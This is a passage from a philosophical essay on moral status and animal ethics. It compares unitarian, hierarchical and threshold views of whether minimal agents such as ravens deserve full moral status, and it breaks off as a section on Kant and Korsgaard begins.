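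It is also hard to see how to settle conflicts if nobody's good outranks anyone else's. Perry (2023), in *Dignity Beyond the Human*, proposes a way to do so without a hierarchy. On this view, every being that can value things has an interest in leading a life that is valuable by its own standards, and an equally strong right to have others consider that interest. When we must choose between two beings, we favour the one that is further from leading such a life. That will often be a drowning human rather than a drowning dog, since the human usually has more left to do, but it might be a puppy rather than someone who has already had a long and happy life.

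Perry criticises Alasdair Cochrane, another defender of animal rights, for saying that humans and animals have equal value while letting the strength of their rights vary. On Perry's account, everyone's basic right is equally strong, but it is a right to consideration, so people can consider the raven properly and still decide against it. Perry says that those who deliberate must respect each being as separate and not just add up interests. This gives the raven more protection than Singer does, though how much more depends on how the deliberation goes.

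A unitarian argument for claim B would have to combine Kagan's view that agency is enough to matter, the view that there is only one moral status, and protections as strong as Regan's. Sebo comes closest, holding that even simple perceptual agents have a right to life and that everyone with moral standing has it equally. But Sebo also accepts that one can't infer what treatment a being is owed from its kind of status.

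### Kagan's case for hierarchy

Kagan thinks that a hierarchy of moral status follows naturally from two plausible ideas: the features that give a being moral standing come in degrees, and, unless something prevents it, we should expect a being with more of them to count for more. On this view, the woman should have a higher status than the raven because she has a richer emotional life and is a more sophisticated agent. Some animals should have a higher status than others for the same reason.

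Fischer (2019), reviewing Kagan's *How to Count Animals, More or Less*, is not convinced by this argument alone. Even if agency or sentience comes in degrees, the threshold for full moral status could be very low, and everyone above it could have equal status. Similarly, a job may require a university degree without favouring applicants who have two. Kagan's argument still puts the burden on his opponents to explain why additional capacity makes no difference.

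Kagan also relies on cases, such as one in which a person and a mouse have equally bad toothaches that will last equally long, and there is only enough painkiller for one of them. He is strongly inclined to help the person. But Allegri (2021) points out in *Unitarianism or Hierarchical Approach for Moral Status?* that Kagan himself sees a problem with the example. The person may remember the toothache for years, while the mouse may forget it at once. If so, the person has more to lose, and a unitarian can also recommend helping the person.

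The example depends on a distinction, described by Allegri, that DeGrazia (2008) drew in *Moral Status As a Matter of Degree?* between two models of what degrees of status might be. On the unequal consideration model, the same interest counts for less in a being of lower status, so a lizard's pain matters less than an equal human pain. There might be just two tiers, with persons above all other sentient beings, or a sliding scale, with great apes and dolphins a little below humans, elephants and monkeys below them, and so on down to rodents and beyond. On the unequal interests model, equal pains count equally, but persons have more at stake in other ways, especially when their lives are in danger.

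DeGrazia thought we could describe even the unequal interests model as giving persons a higher status. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman disagrees, arguing that we don't need degrees of status to explain why causing more harm is worse than causing less. In *Self-serving bias and the structure of moral status*, Douglas describes DeGrazia as tentatively defending an Interests Model on which all sentient beings have the same status, though some are owed more. So people can agree about how to treat the mouse and still disagree about whether it has a lower status.

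Allegri infers that the dispute has little practical importance, because both sides can say that animals have strong protection against suffering and early death. This seems right about factory farming, which Kagan condemns as strongly as any unitarian does, but wrong about full moral status. A reason strong enough to stop us from killing a raven for food might not be strong enough to stop us from killing it to save two people.

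### The person and the mouse

Kagan's main argument against unitarianism concerns the distribution of welfare. Many philosophers think it matters how well off the recipient of a benefit is, as well as how large the benefit is. Prioritarians, for example, give extra weight to benefits for those who are worse off. Kagan argues that applying such a principle to animals while counting everyone equally leads to absurd results.

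We can see this with a simple prioritarian rule, on which the value of a unit of welfare is 1 divided by the recipient's current level. Suppose a comfortable person is at level 80, a poor person is at 20, and a mouse doing well for a mouse is at 4. In a review of *How to Count Animals, more or less*, Sebo mentions a formula that multiplies a being's well-being by its degree of status. We can adapt that formula here, giving people a status of 1 and the mouse a status of one hundredth.

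| Who gains one unit | Level now | Value with equal weights | Value with status weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable person | 80 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| Poor person | 20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Mouse | 4 | 0.25 | 0.0025 |

With equal weights, giving a unit to the mouse is five times as valuable as giving it to the poor person. Mice are so numerous that we might have to spend on them much of what we now spend on poverty. Kagan finds it impossible to believe that we should be "leaving expensive cheeses around for the mice to eat". With status weights, helping the poor person is twenty times as valuable as helping the mouse. Kagan argues that the other familiar principles of distribution, including those that favour equality, giving everyone enough, or giving people what they deserve, raise the same problem. He concludes that we should keep a distributive principle of this kind and give up unitarianism.

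How an egalitarian adjusts for status matters a lot. It would make more sense to ask whether each being has as much welfare as suits its status than to multiply its welfare by its status before comparing. If the mouse's status is one hundredth of a person's, multiplying would put it at 0.04, which makes the inequality look even worse. With the first method, the result depends on the mouse's status, which the argument doesn't establish. If its status is one twentieth, it should have one twentieth of a person's welfare, so a mouse at 4 has exactly its share compared with a person at 80. If its status is one hundredth, it already has five times its share.

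Brouwer and van der Deijl deny that unitarians have to favour mice. Suppose we have $10 to spend on either a malaria net for a poor person or a fancy cheese for a mouse. The net might do the person far more good than any cheese could do the mouse. If the net gives the person 10 units and the cheese gives the mouse half a unit, then under the rule above the net has a value of 0.5 (10 × 0.05) and the cheese 0.125 (0.5 × 0.25). The person should therefore get the net, even though both beings count equally.

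I think this reply works for malaria nets but not in every case. A $10 treat that gives the comfortable person one unit is worth only 0.0125, a tenth as much as the cheese. The mouse can take priority even over the poor person if the rule favors the worse off more strongly. For example, if we divide by the square of each being's level, the net is worth 0.025 and the cheese about 0.031. Brouwer and van der Deijl accept that the result depends on how prioritarians weigh the size of a benefit against the recipient's level of welfare, and they suspect that their reply fails for the view that everyone should have enough.

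Their other reply is that we may not know how to make mice much better off. We can't do much to lengthen their lives, leaving cheese out might disturb their habitat, and making them safer might harm other animals. This makes unitarianism less demanding in practice, but the view still implies that we should help mice first if we found a way to do it with few resources.

Sebo is willing to accept such implications. People underestimate what animals can do and feel, they favour their own species, and they know they would have to change almost everything about their lives if animals mattered more. Sebo therefore thinks our intuitions about mice and people are weak evidence for hierarchy. We can't just adjust them upwards, because our sense of how much to adjust them will be biased too. Sebo would rely more on general principles such as equal consideration.

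Elmore (2022), in *Review of How to Count Animals, more or less*, answers that a common bias needn't have affected Kagan, who thinks our treatment of animals is appalling, and that people who work in animal ethics may themselves be biased against hierarchy. That is fair, but it leaves us with conflicting intuitions and no obvious way to choose between them. Fischer adds that Kagan doesn't usually give ordinary intuitions much weight, so he needs to explain why these ones are trustworthy. Brouwer and van der Deijl make a similar point about Kagan's first book, *The Limits of Morality*, in which he defended a very demanding morality against the complaint that it requires too much.

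### The castaway and the fish

The distribution argument is about whom we should help, whereas full moral status is mainly a protection against being killed or used. Another of Kagan's arguments addresses that protection more directly. Suppose a castaway on a desert island will starve unless he kills and eats a fish. Almost everyone thinks he may. But he may not kill an innocent person to save his own life, so if the fish had the same right to life as a person, he would have to starve.

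Many who believe in rights think that a right gives way when enough is at stake. Suppose killing one innocent person is permissible only if it saves a thousand others. A unitarian has to use the same threshold for the fish, and saving one castaway falls far short of it. According to Sebo's summary, Kagan argues that lowering the threshold for the fish because it has less to lose would conflict with how we set thresholds for people. We don't think, for example, that it takes fewer lives to justify killing a man of ninety than a man of thirty.

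Kagan also rejects the view that only persons have rights and that animals should be treated in whatever way does the most good, though it would avoid the problem. The capacities that seem to ground rights, such as agency and autonomy, come in degrees, and many animals have them to some degree. He therefore thinks animals have rights, but weaker ones, so it takes much less to justify killing a fish than killing a person.

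If agency grounds rights, this gives simpler agents more than claim A requires. The raven would have a right not to be killed, which a trivial gain to others could not override. But the right would be weaker than the woman's because the raven has less agency. A unitarian can still say that the castaway must starve, or that our reaction to the case is another product of bias, but either reply would take a lot of confidence in unitarianism.

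### Counting capacity twice

The most serious objection to Kagan's status weights may be that they count the same facts twice. The woman's mental capacities already explain why she has more to lose than the raven. Kagan uses many of the same capacities to give her a higher status, which then increases the weight of what she has to lose. In the earlier example, she had 20 times as much to lose. If the raven's status is also one twentieth of hers, her loss counts 400 times as much. Brouwer and van der Deijl think this is unfair to animals and unnecessary, since unitarians can already explain why we should save the woman. Delon likewise argues that our obligations to different animals may vary with their capacity for welfare, but that this capacity shouldn't also determine how much their interests count.

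In other cases the capacities seem irrelevant. Brouwer and van der Deijl imagine a villain who forces us to inflict a fixed amount of pain on either a human or an animal, each of whom will forget it immediately afterwards. The human's ability to appreciate fine art seems to give us no reason to choose one over the other.

A defender of Kagan could say that the same fact may be relevant to two questions. A woman's ability to make plans helps explain how much she loses if she dies. It might also explain why others should let her decide how to live. This isn't double counting, because the reason to let her decide isn't about the size of her loss.

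This defence works better for rights than for pains. It is hard to see how being a better planner could make a toothache worse if the planning doesn't affect how the toothache feels or what it leads to, but it could more plausibly strengthen someone's claim not to be used in other people's plans. So one might accept that equal pains count equally and still think that protection against being killed or used rises with agency. DeGrazia and Millum's theory in *Moral Status* has roughly this structure, but with self-awareness in place of agency. Someone with such a view could accept everything Brouwer and van der Deijl say about pain and still reject claim B.

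### Differences between human adults

If moral status rises with capacity, human adults should differ in status too. If one adult plans and reasons better than another, a strictly scalar view implies that killing the first would be slightly worse. Kagan calls this the problem of normal variation.

Kagan isn't very troubled by it, because the differences between ordinary adults are tiny compared with the gap between a fly and a person, and we may be justified in ignoring them. But he recognises that many people will find even a tiny difference unacceptable. He also considers the idea that status rises through the animal kingdom and then levels off among normal humans, but objects that it would be odd if small differences stopped mattering only in the range where we happen to be.

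Kagan's solution is that status might rise in steps. He explains the steps by appealing to what he calls practical realism, the view that we should judge moral rules by how well they would work for agents with our actual limits of knowledge and motivation. A rule against harming the innocent is a good one for people like us, because we would make too many mistakes if we tried to calculate the consequences each time. We would also be bad at using a rule with hundreds of levels of status, so Kagan guesses that the best rules would have about half a dozen at most. All normal human adults would then share one level.

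He offers a rough illustration of the levels below persons, while admitting that he knows too little about animals to be confident:

- the most intelligent animals, such as dolphins, whales, squid and great apes
- highly intelligent animals, such as dogs, pigs and parrots
- middling animals, such as rabbits, cows and squirrels
- lower animals, such as other birds, fish and reptiles
- the lowest animals, such as insects and spiders.

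Taken literally, this puts the raven with the fish, two levels below the parrot. That looks like a mistake, given how ravens hide and protect their food. Kagan would presumably agree to move the raven up, but the example shows how much a being's protection could depend on who draws up the groups.

According to Sebo, Kagan thinks that some moral theories would make the limited hierarchy literally true, while others would make it only a useful fiction. If it is a fiction, the problem of normal variation remains, because the woman and her colleague would still differ in status, even though we would do better not to act on the difference. If it is literally true, they are equal, but partly because other people are bad at detecting the difference in their capacities. Many who believe in basic equality would hope for a reason that had more to do with the two people themselves.

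Mary Anne Warren, who also thinks that status comes in degrees, faces a similar difficulty. On her view, status rises with the relevant properties until a being reaches full moral status, and having more of them doesn't raise it further. Lovering (2004), in *Mary Anne Warren on "Full" Moral Status*, examines two of her arguments for this. One is the pragmatic argument that few of us could hope to live well without the rights that full moral status brings. Lovering objects that Warren herself defines moral status as something a being has because its needs matter in their own right, not merely because protecting it benefits others. A racist could also argue that giving full moral status only to white people would help white people to flourish.

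Warren could answer that practical benefits may never override a status someone has because of their own capacities. That would protect all normal adults. Lovering replies that it would not protect infants, since Warren thinks their full status depends partly on practical considerations. A racist could still deny full status to infants who weren't white.

Kagan's practical realism is less vulnerable to this objection. He asks which rules would be best according to a general moral theory, and rules chosen for the benefit of one race will not be best according to a theory that gives weight to everyone's interests. But on his view, too, the status of those the rules protect depends partly on facts about the people who follow the rules.

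Warren also argues that her principle fits our intuitions. Most of us think we have stronger obligations to a chimpanzee than to a mouse, and stronger ones to a human than to a chimpanzee, but equal ones to any two normal adults. Lovering offers cases against it. In one, you must let one of two adults die, and they are alike except that one reasons better. Warren's principle seems to imply that you should toss a coin, but Lovering thinks it would be worse if the better reasoner died.

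I don't share that reaction, and I suspect many readers won't either. Even those who do could explain it without differences in status, because they might think the better reasoner has more to lose, or that the world would lose more. In another of Lovering's cases, one of the two adults is your relative, but as we have seen, a special reason to help a relative doesn't give the relative a higher status. Lovering is more persuasive about a being whose capacities exceed ours by a factor of millions. Someone who thinks our greater capacities give us a higher status than chimpanzees needs to explain why that being's greater capacities wouldn't give it a higher status than us.

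### Beings with less agency than ours

If agency grounds moral status, then on a scalar view any shortfall in agency reduces a being's protection. A being nearly as good as we are at planning and weighing reasons would have nearly our status, and a raven would have much less. If there are only a few levels of status, the nearly human agent might still have full moral status, because we would make too many mistakes trying to detect such a small difference. This argument would not raise the raven's status, because the difference between a raven and a person is easy to see.

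Kagan allows exceptions for individuals. If a golden retriever took a miraculous vitamin and started discussing its plans for next summer, we should give it the status of a person, even though it would still be a dog. A raven that did the same would also qualify, but because it had become a much more sophisticated agent, not because it had been an agent all along.

Practical realism could also lead back to unitarianism. Kagan admits that if people were hopeless at applying any distinctions of status, the best rules might give everyone with moral standing the same status. But he thinks people are more capable than that, since they can at least tell persons from other animals. Even if he were wrong, people would have to be able to respect this single status in ravens, mice and flies as well as in one another, and it is doubtful that they could if it came with all the protections that human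 adults now have.

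## Arguments for a threshold above which all have equal status

If moral status always rises with capacity, the woman in the office has a slightly lower status than a colleague who reasons better. A threshold view avoids this by holding that more of a capacity makes no difference once a being has enough of it. A threshold could also take us from claim A to claim B, provided that every agent is above it. Defenders of a threshold have to explain why extra capacity stops mattering at some point, and anyone who uses it to support claim B also has to explain why that point is low enough to include every agent.

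### Points inside a circle

The standard account of how unequal capacities can support equal status comes from Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published in 1971). Some points inside a circle are nearer the centre than others, but all are equally inside it. Rawls calls being inside the circle a range property, which things can have equally even though they differ in the measurements that give it to them.

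For Rawls, the range property that matters in people is the capacity for moral personality, which is the ability to form a conception of one's own good and to have a sense of justice. Anyone who has this capacity to a certain minimum degree is entitled to the same basic liberties as everyone else. Rawls treats unusual skill at applying principles of justice as a natural asset like any other. People who have it may become judges and receive the benefits of the job, but they don't get a larger share of basic rights.

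Rawls also explains why people suspect that unequal capacities must lead to unequal rights. They assume a theory on which we should maximise something. If we had to produce as much satisfaction as possible, and some people had a greater capacity for satisfaction, we might have reason to give them more. Rawls's theory doesn't require us to maximise anything, so it gives us no reason to look for such differences.

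The circle example shows that beings with unequal capacities can be equal in status, but not that we should accept this equality. Rawls admits that "none of this is literally argument". The two points are equally inside the circle but at different distances from its centre, and geometry doesn't determine which of these facts we should care about.

Rawls argues that moral personality is sufficient for equal justice but leaves open whether it is necessary, and he doesn't say that beings outside the range have a lower status. He also says that his theory gives no account of how we should treat animals. A raven presumably has no sense of justice, so his argument doesn't show that it has the same status as the woman, but it might have that status for some other reason.

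### Declining to measure

Carter (2021) defends range properties in *Basic Equality Revisited* by appealing to "opacity respect". On this view, respecting someone as an agent involves treating her as opaque. We accept her as the competent person she presents herself as, and don't try to measure how competent she is.

Suppose the woman's employer assessed whether she was rational enough to run her own life and gave her 71 out of 100. She could reasonably feel insulted, and a score of 95 would hardly be better. If respect rules out this kind of inspection, we have a reason not to base her status on the result. This reason, opacity respect, seems better than Kagan's practical realism because it has more to do with her, while practical realism relies on other people's limitations.

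Carter doesn't deny that the underlying differences exist. Carter argues that people construct one another's moral or political status, and that they ought to make it depend on the range property and not directly on the underlying capacities. This view won't satisfy anyone who thinks the woman and her colleague were equals before anybody decided how to treat them.

Another worry is that requiring opacity respect might absurdly forbid much everyday assessment, such as marking essays or judging which friends can keep a secret. Carter (2019), in *Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy*, responds to Christopher Nathan, who raised this worry, by distinguishing two versions of the account. One requires opacity respect only from the state in its dealings with citizens. The other also requires individuals to show it, but only towards one another's basic capacities as agents, while the state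 must show it towards certain less basic capacities as well. Under the second version, an employer could presumably test how well the woman writes reports, but not whether she is fit to choose her own friends.

We still can't use opacity respect to decide where to put the threshold, because it gives us a reason to stop looking only after someone has looked closely enough to see that the woman is an agent of the right kind and the office thermostat isn't.

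Carter's argument also seems to fit ravens poorly. The researchers who tested whether ravens keep track of their own knowledge may have bothered the birds, but it is hard to see how they could have humiliated them. If the objection to measuring people is that it exposes them in a way they could resent, it applies only to agents with some sense of how they appear to others. So even if Carter is right to ignore differences above the threshold, his argument suggests a threshold well above the mere pursuit of goals.

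### Killing above and below the line

McMahan's earlier book *The Ethics of Killing* presents the most detailed threshold view about killing. *Challenges to Human Equality* (McMahan 2008) restates this view and then raises several objections to it. The view has two tiers, separated by what McMahan calls the threshold of respect. Beings above the threshold are persons, who are self-conscious and at least minimally rational.

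According to what McMahan calls the equal wrongness thesis, all wrongful killings of individuals above the threshold are equally wrong. The thesis allows wrongness to vary with the killer's intentions and with whether the victim has made herself liable to be killed. It covers only the wrong of causing death, so killing someone painfully is still worse than killing her painlessly, because inflicting the pain is a second wrong.

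Below the threshold, the wrongness of killing depends on how strong an interest the victim has in staying alive. McMahan measures this by the victim's "time-relative interest", which is roughly the good its future would contain, discounted if its psychological connections to its future self, such as memory and anticipation, are weak. Suppose a raven's future contains 50 units of good, but its connections to that future are weak enough to reduce its interest in staying alive to 5. If a fish's interest is 1, killing the raven is five times as bad as killing the fish. But if a woman has 100 units to lose and her elderly neighbour has 10, killing one is as wrong as killing the other, because both are persons and therefore above the threshold.

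Several of McMahan's objections are about ignoring how much the victim loses. It is worse to break someone's leg than to break her toe. It is worse to knock her unconscious for a year than for a day. Being unconscious deprives her of the same thing that death does, conscious life, so it would be strange if the length of the loss mattered only when she eventually woke up. And if a runaway train is about to kill hundreds of people, and we can divert it only towards a man of 90 or a man of 20, many people think we should divert it towards the older man. (Others think that equality requires us to toss a coin.)

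These objections may count more against the equal wrongness thesis than against the idea of full moral status. Stealing a thousand pounds is worse than stealing ten, but the owner has the same right to refuse in both cases. Similarly, killing a man of 20 could be worse than killing a man of 90 because it does more harm. The two men would still have equal protection against being sacrificed if justifying either killing required saving the same number of lives.

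The objections to the threshold itself are harder to answer. Everyone begins life below it and develops gradually, so it is difficult to believe that a child suddenly becomes everyone else's equal. It is also unclear where the threshold could go. One low enough to include very young children should include chimpanzees too, while one high enough to exclude all animals also excludes young children and some adults with severe cognitive disabilities. McMahan himself says that any child who understands that it has a future and can act for reasons is a person.

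McMahan proposes an intermediate status, between two thresholds, to reduce these problems. Below the lower threshold are conscious beings that clearly lack self-consciousness, rationality and autonomy, and we may trade their interests against one another for the greater good. Above the higher one are persons, who all have the strongest protection. Beings in between have some protection, which gets stronger as their psychological capacities increase. We could sacrifice a being just above the lower threshold to prevent a harm only slightly greater than the harm to it. A being just below the higher threshold would be almost as well protected as a person, so a growing child's protection would increase only slightly when the child became a full equal.

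Ebert (2018) argues in *Mental-Threshold Egalitarianism* that intermediate status doesn't solve the problem, because any line between statuses attaches a momentous difference in status to an insignificant difference in capacity. This seems a fair criticism of the version in *The Ethics of Killing*, which gave all intermediate beings the same status and so replaced one large jump with two smaller ones. The graded version is better, but it still faces a problem at the higher threshold. McMahan asks whether we could ever sacrifice someone just above that threshold to save a large number of beings just below it. If we couldn't, a tiny difference in capacity would outweigh any number of lives. If we could, it is hard to see how this person would have the same protection as the most capable people, as the view requires.

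McMahan finds it almost unthinkable to give up human equality, but concludes that this equality rests on "distressingly insecure foundations". He doesn't claim to have solved these problems.

### Why should more stop mattering?

Arneson (1999), in *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?*, imagines someone who claims that tallness gives people moral status, that being taller is better, and that everyone over six feet is a first-class citizen. He asks why a person of seven feet wouldn't then have a higher status than someone who only just qualifies. Even an excellent reason for setting the line at six feet rather than five foot eleven wouldn't answer this, because it wouldn't explain why height matters so much below the line and not at all above it.

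Arneson thinks Rawls has no good answer. People vary in how committed they are to being fair and in how well they can work out what fairness requires. If these traits are important enough to separate persons from everything else, Rawls needs to explain why further differences in them don't affect anyone's status. Calling moral personality a range property only restates the claim that these differences don't affect status.

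One solution would be to find a capacity that doesn't come in degrees. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed that persons are beings with second-order volitions, meaning they want certain desires to be the ones that move them to act. The woman has one if she wants to act on her resolution to save half her lunch rather than on her hunger. A being either has second-order volitions or it doesn't, so having them might clearly separate reflective agents from all others.

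Arneson replies by imagining two kinds of deer. They are exactly alike, except that one kind, when in heat, briefly feels revulsion at its ordinary desire to graze and wills that desire to stop. This wish doesn't come from reasoning and has no effect. It would be absurd to give these deer the status of persons and deny it to the others. Arneson also imagines aliens who reason very well and almost always do what they judge best. Their desires rarely conflict with their judgement, so they have never formed any second-order volitions. They still seem to be full moral agents.

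The deer are reflective agents only in the thinnest sense, which is also the sense in which reflection is all or nothing. If reflection must involve some reasoning or evaluation, as the woman's does, it comes in degrees.

Christiano (2014), who thinks that equality rests on our rationality, considers two ways to respond to differences in how rational people are. We could accept that people are equal in one respect and unequal in another. Or we could treat differences above the threshold like differences in natural talent, which may call for some redistribution but don't affect anyone's status. Christiano leans towards the second option but finds neither entirely satisfactory.

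The comparison with talent fits how we treat each other. If the woman's colleague has a better memory, the colleague might get a promotion, but we don't think one would have to save more lives to justify killing her than to justify killing the woman. But perhaps the woman, in turn, merely has more talent than the raven, in which case the raven would have the same status as her. To avoid this conclusion, a defender of the threshold has to say that the raven lacks something different in kind, such as the ability to consider reasons at all. A difference in kind would explain why capacity matters only up to a point. However, the abilities behind it, such as understanding a reason and comparing it with others, seem to develop gradually.

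### Arbitrary lines and vague lines

Even if extra capacity stops mattering at some point, we can ask why it stops there. Giacomo Floris and Dick Timmer press this objection in *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* (*Politics, Philosophy & Economics*, published online November 2025). If the threshold is at 50 on some scale of capacity, a being at 49 just misses it. Nothing about that one point seems important enough to explain a difference in moral status.

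The usual reply is that the threshold is only vague. There is no exact height at which people become tall, but some people are clearly tall and others clearly aren't. Rawls expects moral personality to be an especially vague idea, and warns us not to confuse this vagueness with the claim that basic rights should vary with capacity. Allen Buchanan thinks we are persons because we can hold one another accountable by giving and heeding reasons, and he also accepts that the lower boundary may be fuzzy.

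Floris and Timmer answer that vagueness and arbitrariness are different problems. A threshold is vague if, for some levels of capacity, there is no fact about whether a being is above it, even if we know everything about that being. It is arbitrary if we have no good reason to put it at one level rather than another. Their example is the voting age. Almost everyone agrees that 3 is too young and 30 is too old, and we might narrow the range to between 16 and 21. But we would still have to pick an age within that range without a principled reason.

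They also argue that a grey area must have sharp edges, because otherwise it would spread across the whole scale. If it covers beings from 45 to 55, a being at 44 gets no benefit of the doubt, although it hardly differs from a being at 45. But the grey area doesn't seem to need sharp edges to stay limited. There is no first day on which it becomes unclear whether someone is middle-aged, yet a baby is clearly not middle-aged.

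Their other argument is more convincing. We can tolerate a vague rule when little depends on it, as when parents tell children to play outside until it gets dark. But on a two-tier view, the line determines which beings we may kill for the greater good, so knowing roughly where it falls isn't enough. Treating every being in the grey area as a person, to be cautious, would protect the borderline cases, but it wouldn't explain why beings just below it should get so much less protection.

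Sometimes a small change produces a large one, as when water cools from one degree to just below zero and freezes, which we can explain by how its molecules behave. Floris and Timmer point out that there is no comparable law for how much ability to weigh reasons turns a being into a person. They allow that the right combination of simpler features might "click" and produce something basic like consciousness, but they think this is much less likely for autonomy or rational agency.

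### A scale from 0 to 100

Floris and Timmer conclude that crossing a threshold should still make a difference to a being's status, but only a moderate one. They think any large difference in status between two beings should come mainly from how far above or below the threshold each one is. They call this the moderate discontinuity view.

To see what a threshold implies, suppose the capacity that gives a being moral status runs from 0 to 100, with the threshold at 50. Adapting an example from the paper, we can put a mouse at 10, a dolphin at 40, a three-year-old child at 60 and an adult at 100. Suppose also that each being below the threshold has a status equal to its capacity. Above the threshold, there are three possibilities. Everyone might have a status of 100. Everyone might have a status of 60, only a little more than a being just below the threshold. Or status might start at 60 and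 rise by 2 for each further point of capacity.

| Being | Capacity | Large jump, then equal | Small jump, then equal | Small jump, then rising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Dolphin | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Child | 60 | 100 | 60 | 80 |
| Adult | 100 | 100 | 60 | 160 |

A large jump in status at the threshold makes the child and the adult equals and puts both far above the dolphin, as most believers in human equality want. But the child has two and a half times the dolphin's status mainly because we put the threshold at 50 rather than at 35 or 65. If the jump is small and everyone above it is equal, the adult counts for only one and a half times as much as the dolphin. If status instead keeps rising above the threshold, the adult counts for four times as much as the dolphin, but also twice as much as the child.

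Floris and Timmer infer that we can't consistently believe both that all persons are equal and that persons are far superior to animals. Since hardly anyone will give up the first belief, they argue that we should give up the second. A person's interests would still usually take priority, but minor benefits to people wouldn't justify harming apes or dolphins.

The argument works for the dolphin but not for the mouse. Even with a small jump at the threshold and full equality above it, the adult's status is six times the mouse's. The gap can be much wider if status rises slowly at first and then faster. Suppose that below the threshold, a being's status is its capacity squared, divided by 50. A being just below the threshold still has a status close to 50, so the jump is no larger than before. The dolphin's status is 32, a little over half the adult's 60, and the mouse's is 2, a thirtieth of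 the adult's. So all persons can be equal, and far above mice, without a large jump at the threshold. Floris and Timmer's own view allows this, since the mouse is far below the threshold. Their conclusion about "nonhuman animals" therefore applies only to animals that come close to being persons, and how many of those there are depends partly on facts about animal minds.

It may even be possible to keep persons well above dolphins without a sudden jump in status. Status could rise slowly to 10 at a capacity of 40, then steeply to 100 at a capacity of 60, and stay there. The dolphin, at 40, would then have a tenth of the status of the child, at 60. McMahan's intermediate tier has roughly this shape. Floris and Timmer would probably object that the dolphin and the child are too close in capacity to differ so much in status. But those twenty points might separate beings that can't think about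 their own futures from beings that can, in which case the two wouldn't be close in any sense that matters.

This answers the charge of arbitrariness fairly well, but it makes Arneson's objection worse. The child has twenty points more capacity than the dolphin and ten times its status, but another forty points of capacity would add no status.

The numbers in the table are also only weights, and a weight of 60 wouldn't protect the woman from being sacrificed, because enough mice could outweigh her. We could instead use the numbers to represent how much good it takes to justify killing an individual. The mouse's low number would then mean we could kill it for a fairly modest gain to others. It would have some moral status and some protection, but far less than the woman's.

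### Beings more capable than us

If there is a line between ravens and people, there might be another one above people. McMahan says aliens with much greater psychological capacities than ours might have stronger, though still not absolute, protection than we do. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* explains why this should worry us. Most people would divert a runaway trolley from one human even if it then killed five sheep. If beings of higher status stood to us as we stand to sheep, they might be entitled to let five of us die to save one of them.

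The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks this is a good reason not to create such beings. Ingmar Persson accuses Agar of bias in favour of ordinary humans. Persson argues that we could have no moral objection to the new beings sacrificing us if they only did what morality permits. Agar answers that justice gives priority to the worst off, who would probably be the ordinary humans in a world with both groups.

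Buchanan doubts that enhancing people's abilities would give them a higher moral status than other persons have. On his account, this status depends on being able to take part in mutual accountability. Someone who reasons ten times better than another person can still explain herself to him and listen to his complaints, and he can do the same for her. Both are already full participants, and it is hard to say what further capacity would put one above the other.

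This answer is better than declaring that nothing above the line counts, because it gives a reason. It works less well for beings so advanced that we couldn't follow their explanations at all. They might have some practice among themselves that is as far beyond us as giving reasons is beyond ravens. Buchanan could say that they would still owe us the respect due to persons, since we could still give and heed reasons, but that wouldn't show that their status was no higher than ours.

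Clarke and Savulescu suggest what to do if we can save only one of two people, an ordinary human or an enhanced one, and are unsure whether the enhanced one has a higher status or the same status. They argue that we should save the enhanced one, because this choice can't be wrong. If the two are equal, we may save either. But those who would toss a coin to decide between the man of 20 and the man of 90 will disagree. They think that equals should have equal chances, so always saving the enhanced person would wrong the other one if their status was the same.

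### Where a minimal agent falls

A minimal agent is an intentional agent that is neither reflective nor rational. If the threshold for full moral status is agency itself, every such agent is above it and claim B is true. We would also not have to say how much agency is enough.

We would still have to say where agency begins. Floris and Timmer make this point about autonomy. Choosing between options depends on abilities to collect, understand and remember information. These abilities come in degrees, and we have no principle for deciding how much of each a being needs to have any autonomy at all. The same is true of agency, as we saw with the thermostat and the car's navigation system.

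The low threshold also makes Arneson's objection as strong as possible, because it leaves the widest range of capacities above the line. Arneson imagines a being with very little brain power that sets itself a goal only once a decade, three times in its life. Each time the goal is to have lunch now. The being is an agent because it chooses between two or three simple options, so if agency is the threshold, it has the same protection against being killed as the woman. Few people will believe that. A raven sets itself goals all day long, but its ability to think about how to live is still much closer to this being's than to hers.

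If the threshold requires more than minimal agency, the minimal agent falls below it. It lacks the sense of justice that Rawls requires, and it can't give or heed reasons in the way Buchanan requires. On McMahan's view, its status depends on its other mental capacities. A raven with some awareness of its own future might belong in the intermediate tier, with some protection against being sacrificed. If it lived wholly in the present and had no other higher capacities, it would be in the lowest tier, and we could kill it whenever that did the most good. The lowest tier is for conscious beings, so a minimal agent that felt nothing might fall below even that.

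So the idea of a threshold favours claim B only if we already have a reason to set the threshold at the very bottom. The philosopher Alan Gewirth thought we have such a reason, because he believed that anyone who acts for a purpose at all must claim certain rights.

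## Arguments from what every agent must claim for itself

Gewirth's argument belongs to a family that goes back to Kant. These arguments start from someone doing something, such as the woman putting half her lunch in the office fridge, and concern what she must accept just because she is doing it. They don't depend on measuring anyone's capacities or on how we react to imagined machines. If the woman must claim strong protection for herself, and the only reason she can give is that she is an agent, then consistency seems to require her to grant the same protection to every other agent.

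If this argument works, it is the most direct way to get from agency to full moral status. It would settle both who has protection and how much, so we wouldn't need a separate premise about hierarchy or a reason for putting a threshold in one place rather than another. It would also be hard to reject, since anyone who rejects it is an agent and must make the same claim.

### Kant's dignity and Korsgaard's regress

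*A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value* (2025) opens with Kant's statement that the law-making that determines all value has a dignity, "an unconditioned and incomparable worth". Unconditioned worth doesn't depend on anything else, such as usefulness. Kant concludes in his Formula of Humanity that we must always treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, as an end and never merely as a means. Korsgaard points out in a Tanner lecture, also called *Fellow Creatures*, that utilitarianism in principle allows us to use a human being as a mere means, which for Kant violates that person's dignity. So dignity would supply the part of full moral status that equal consideration of interests leaves out.

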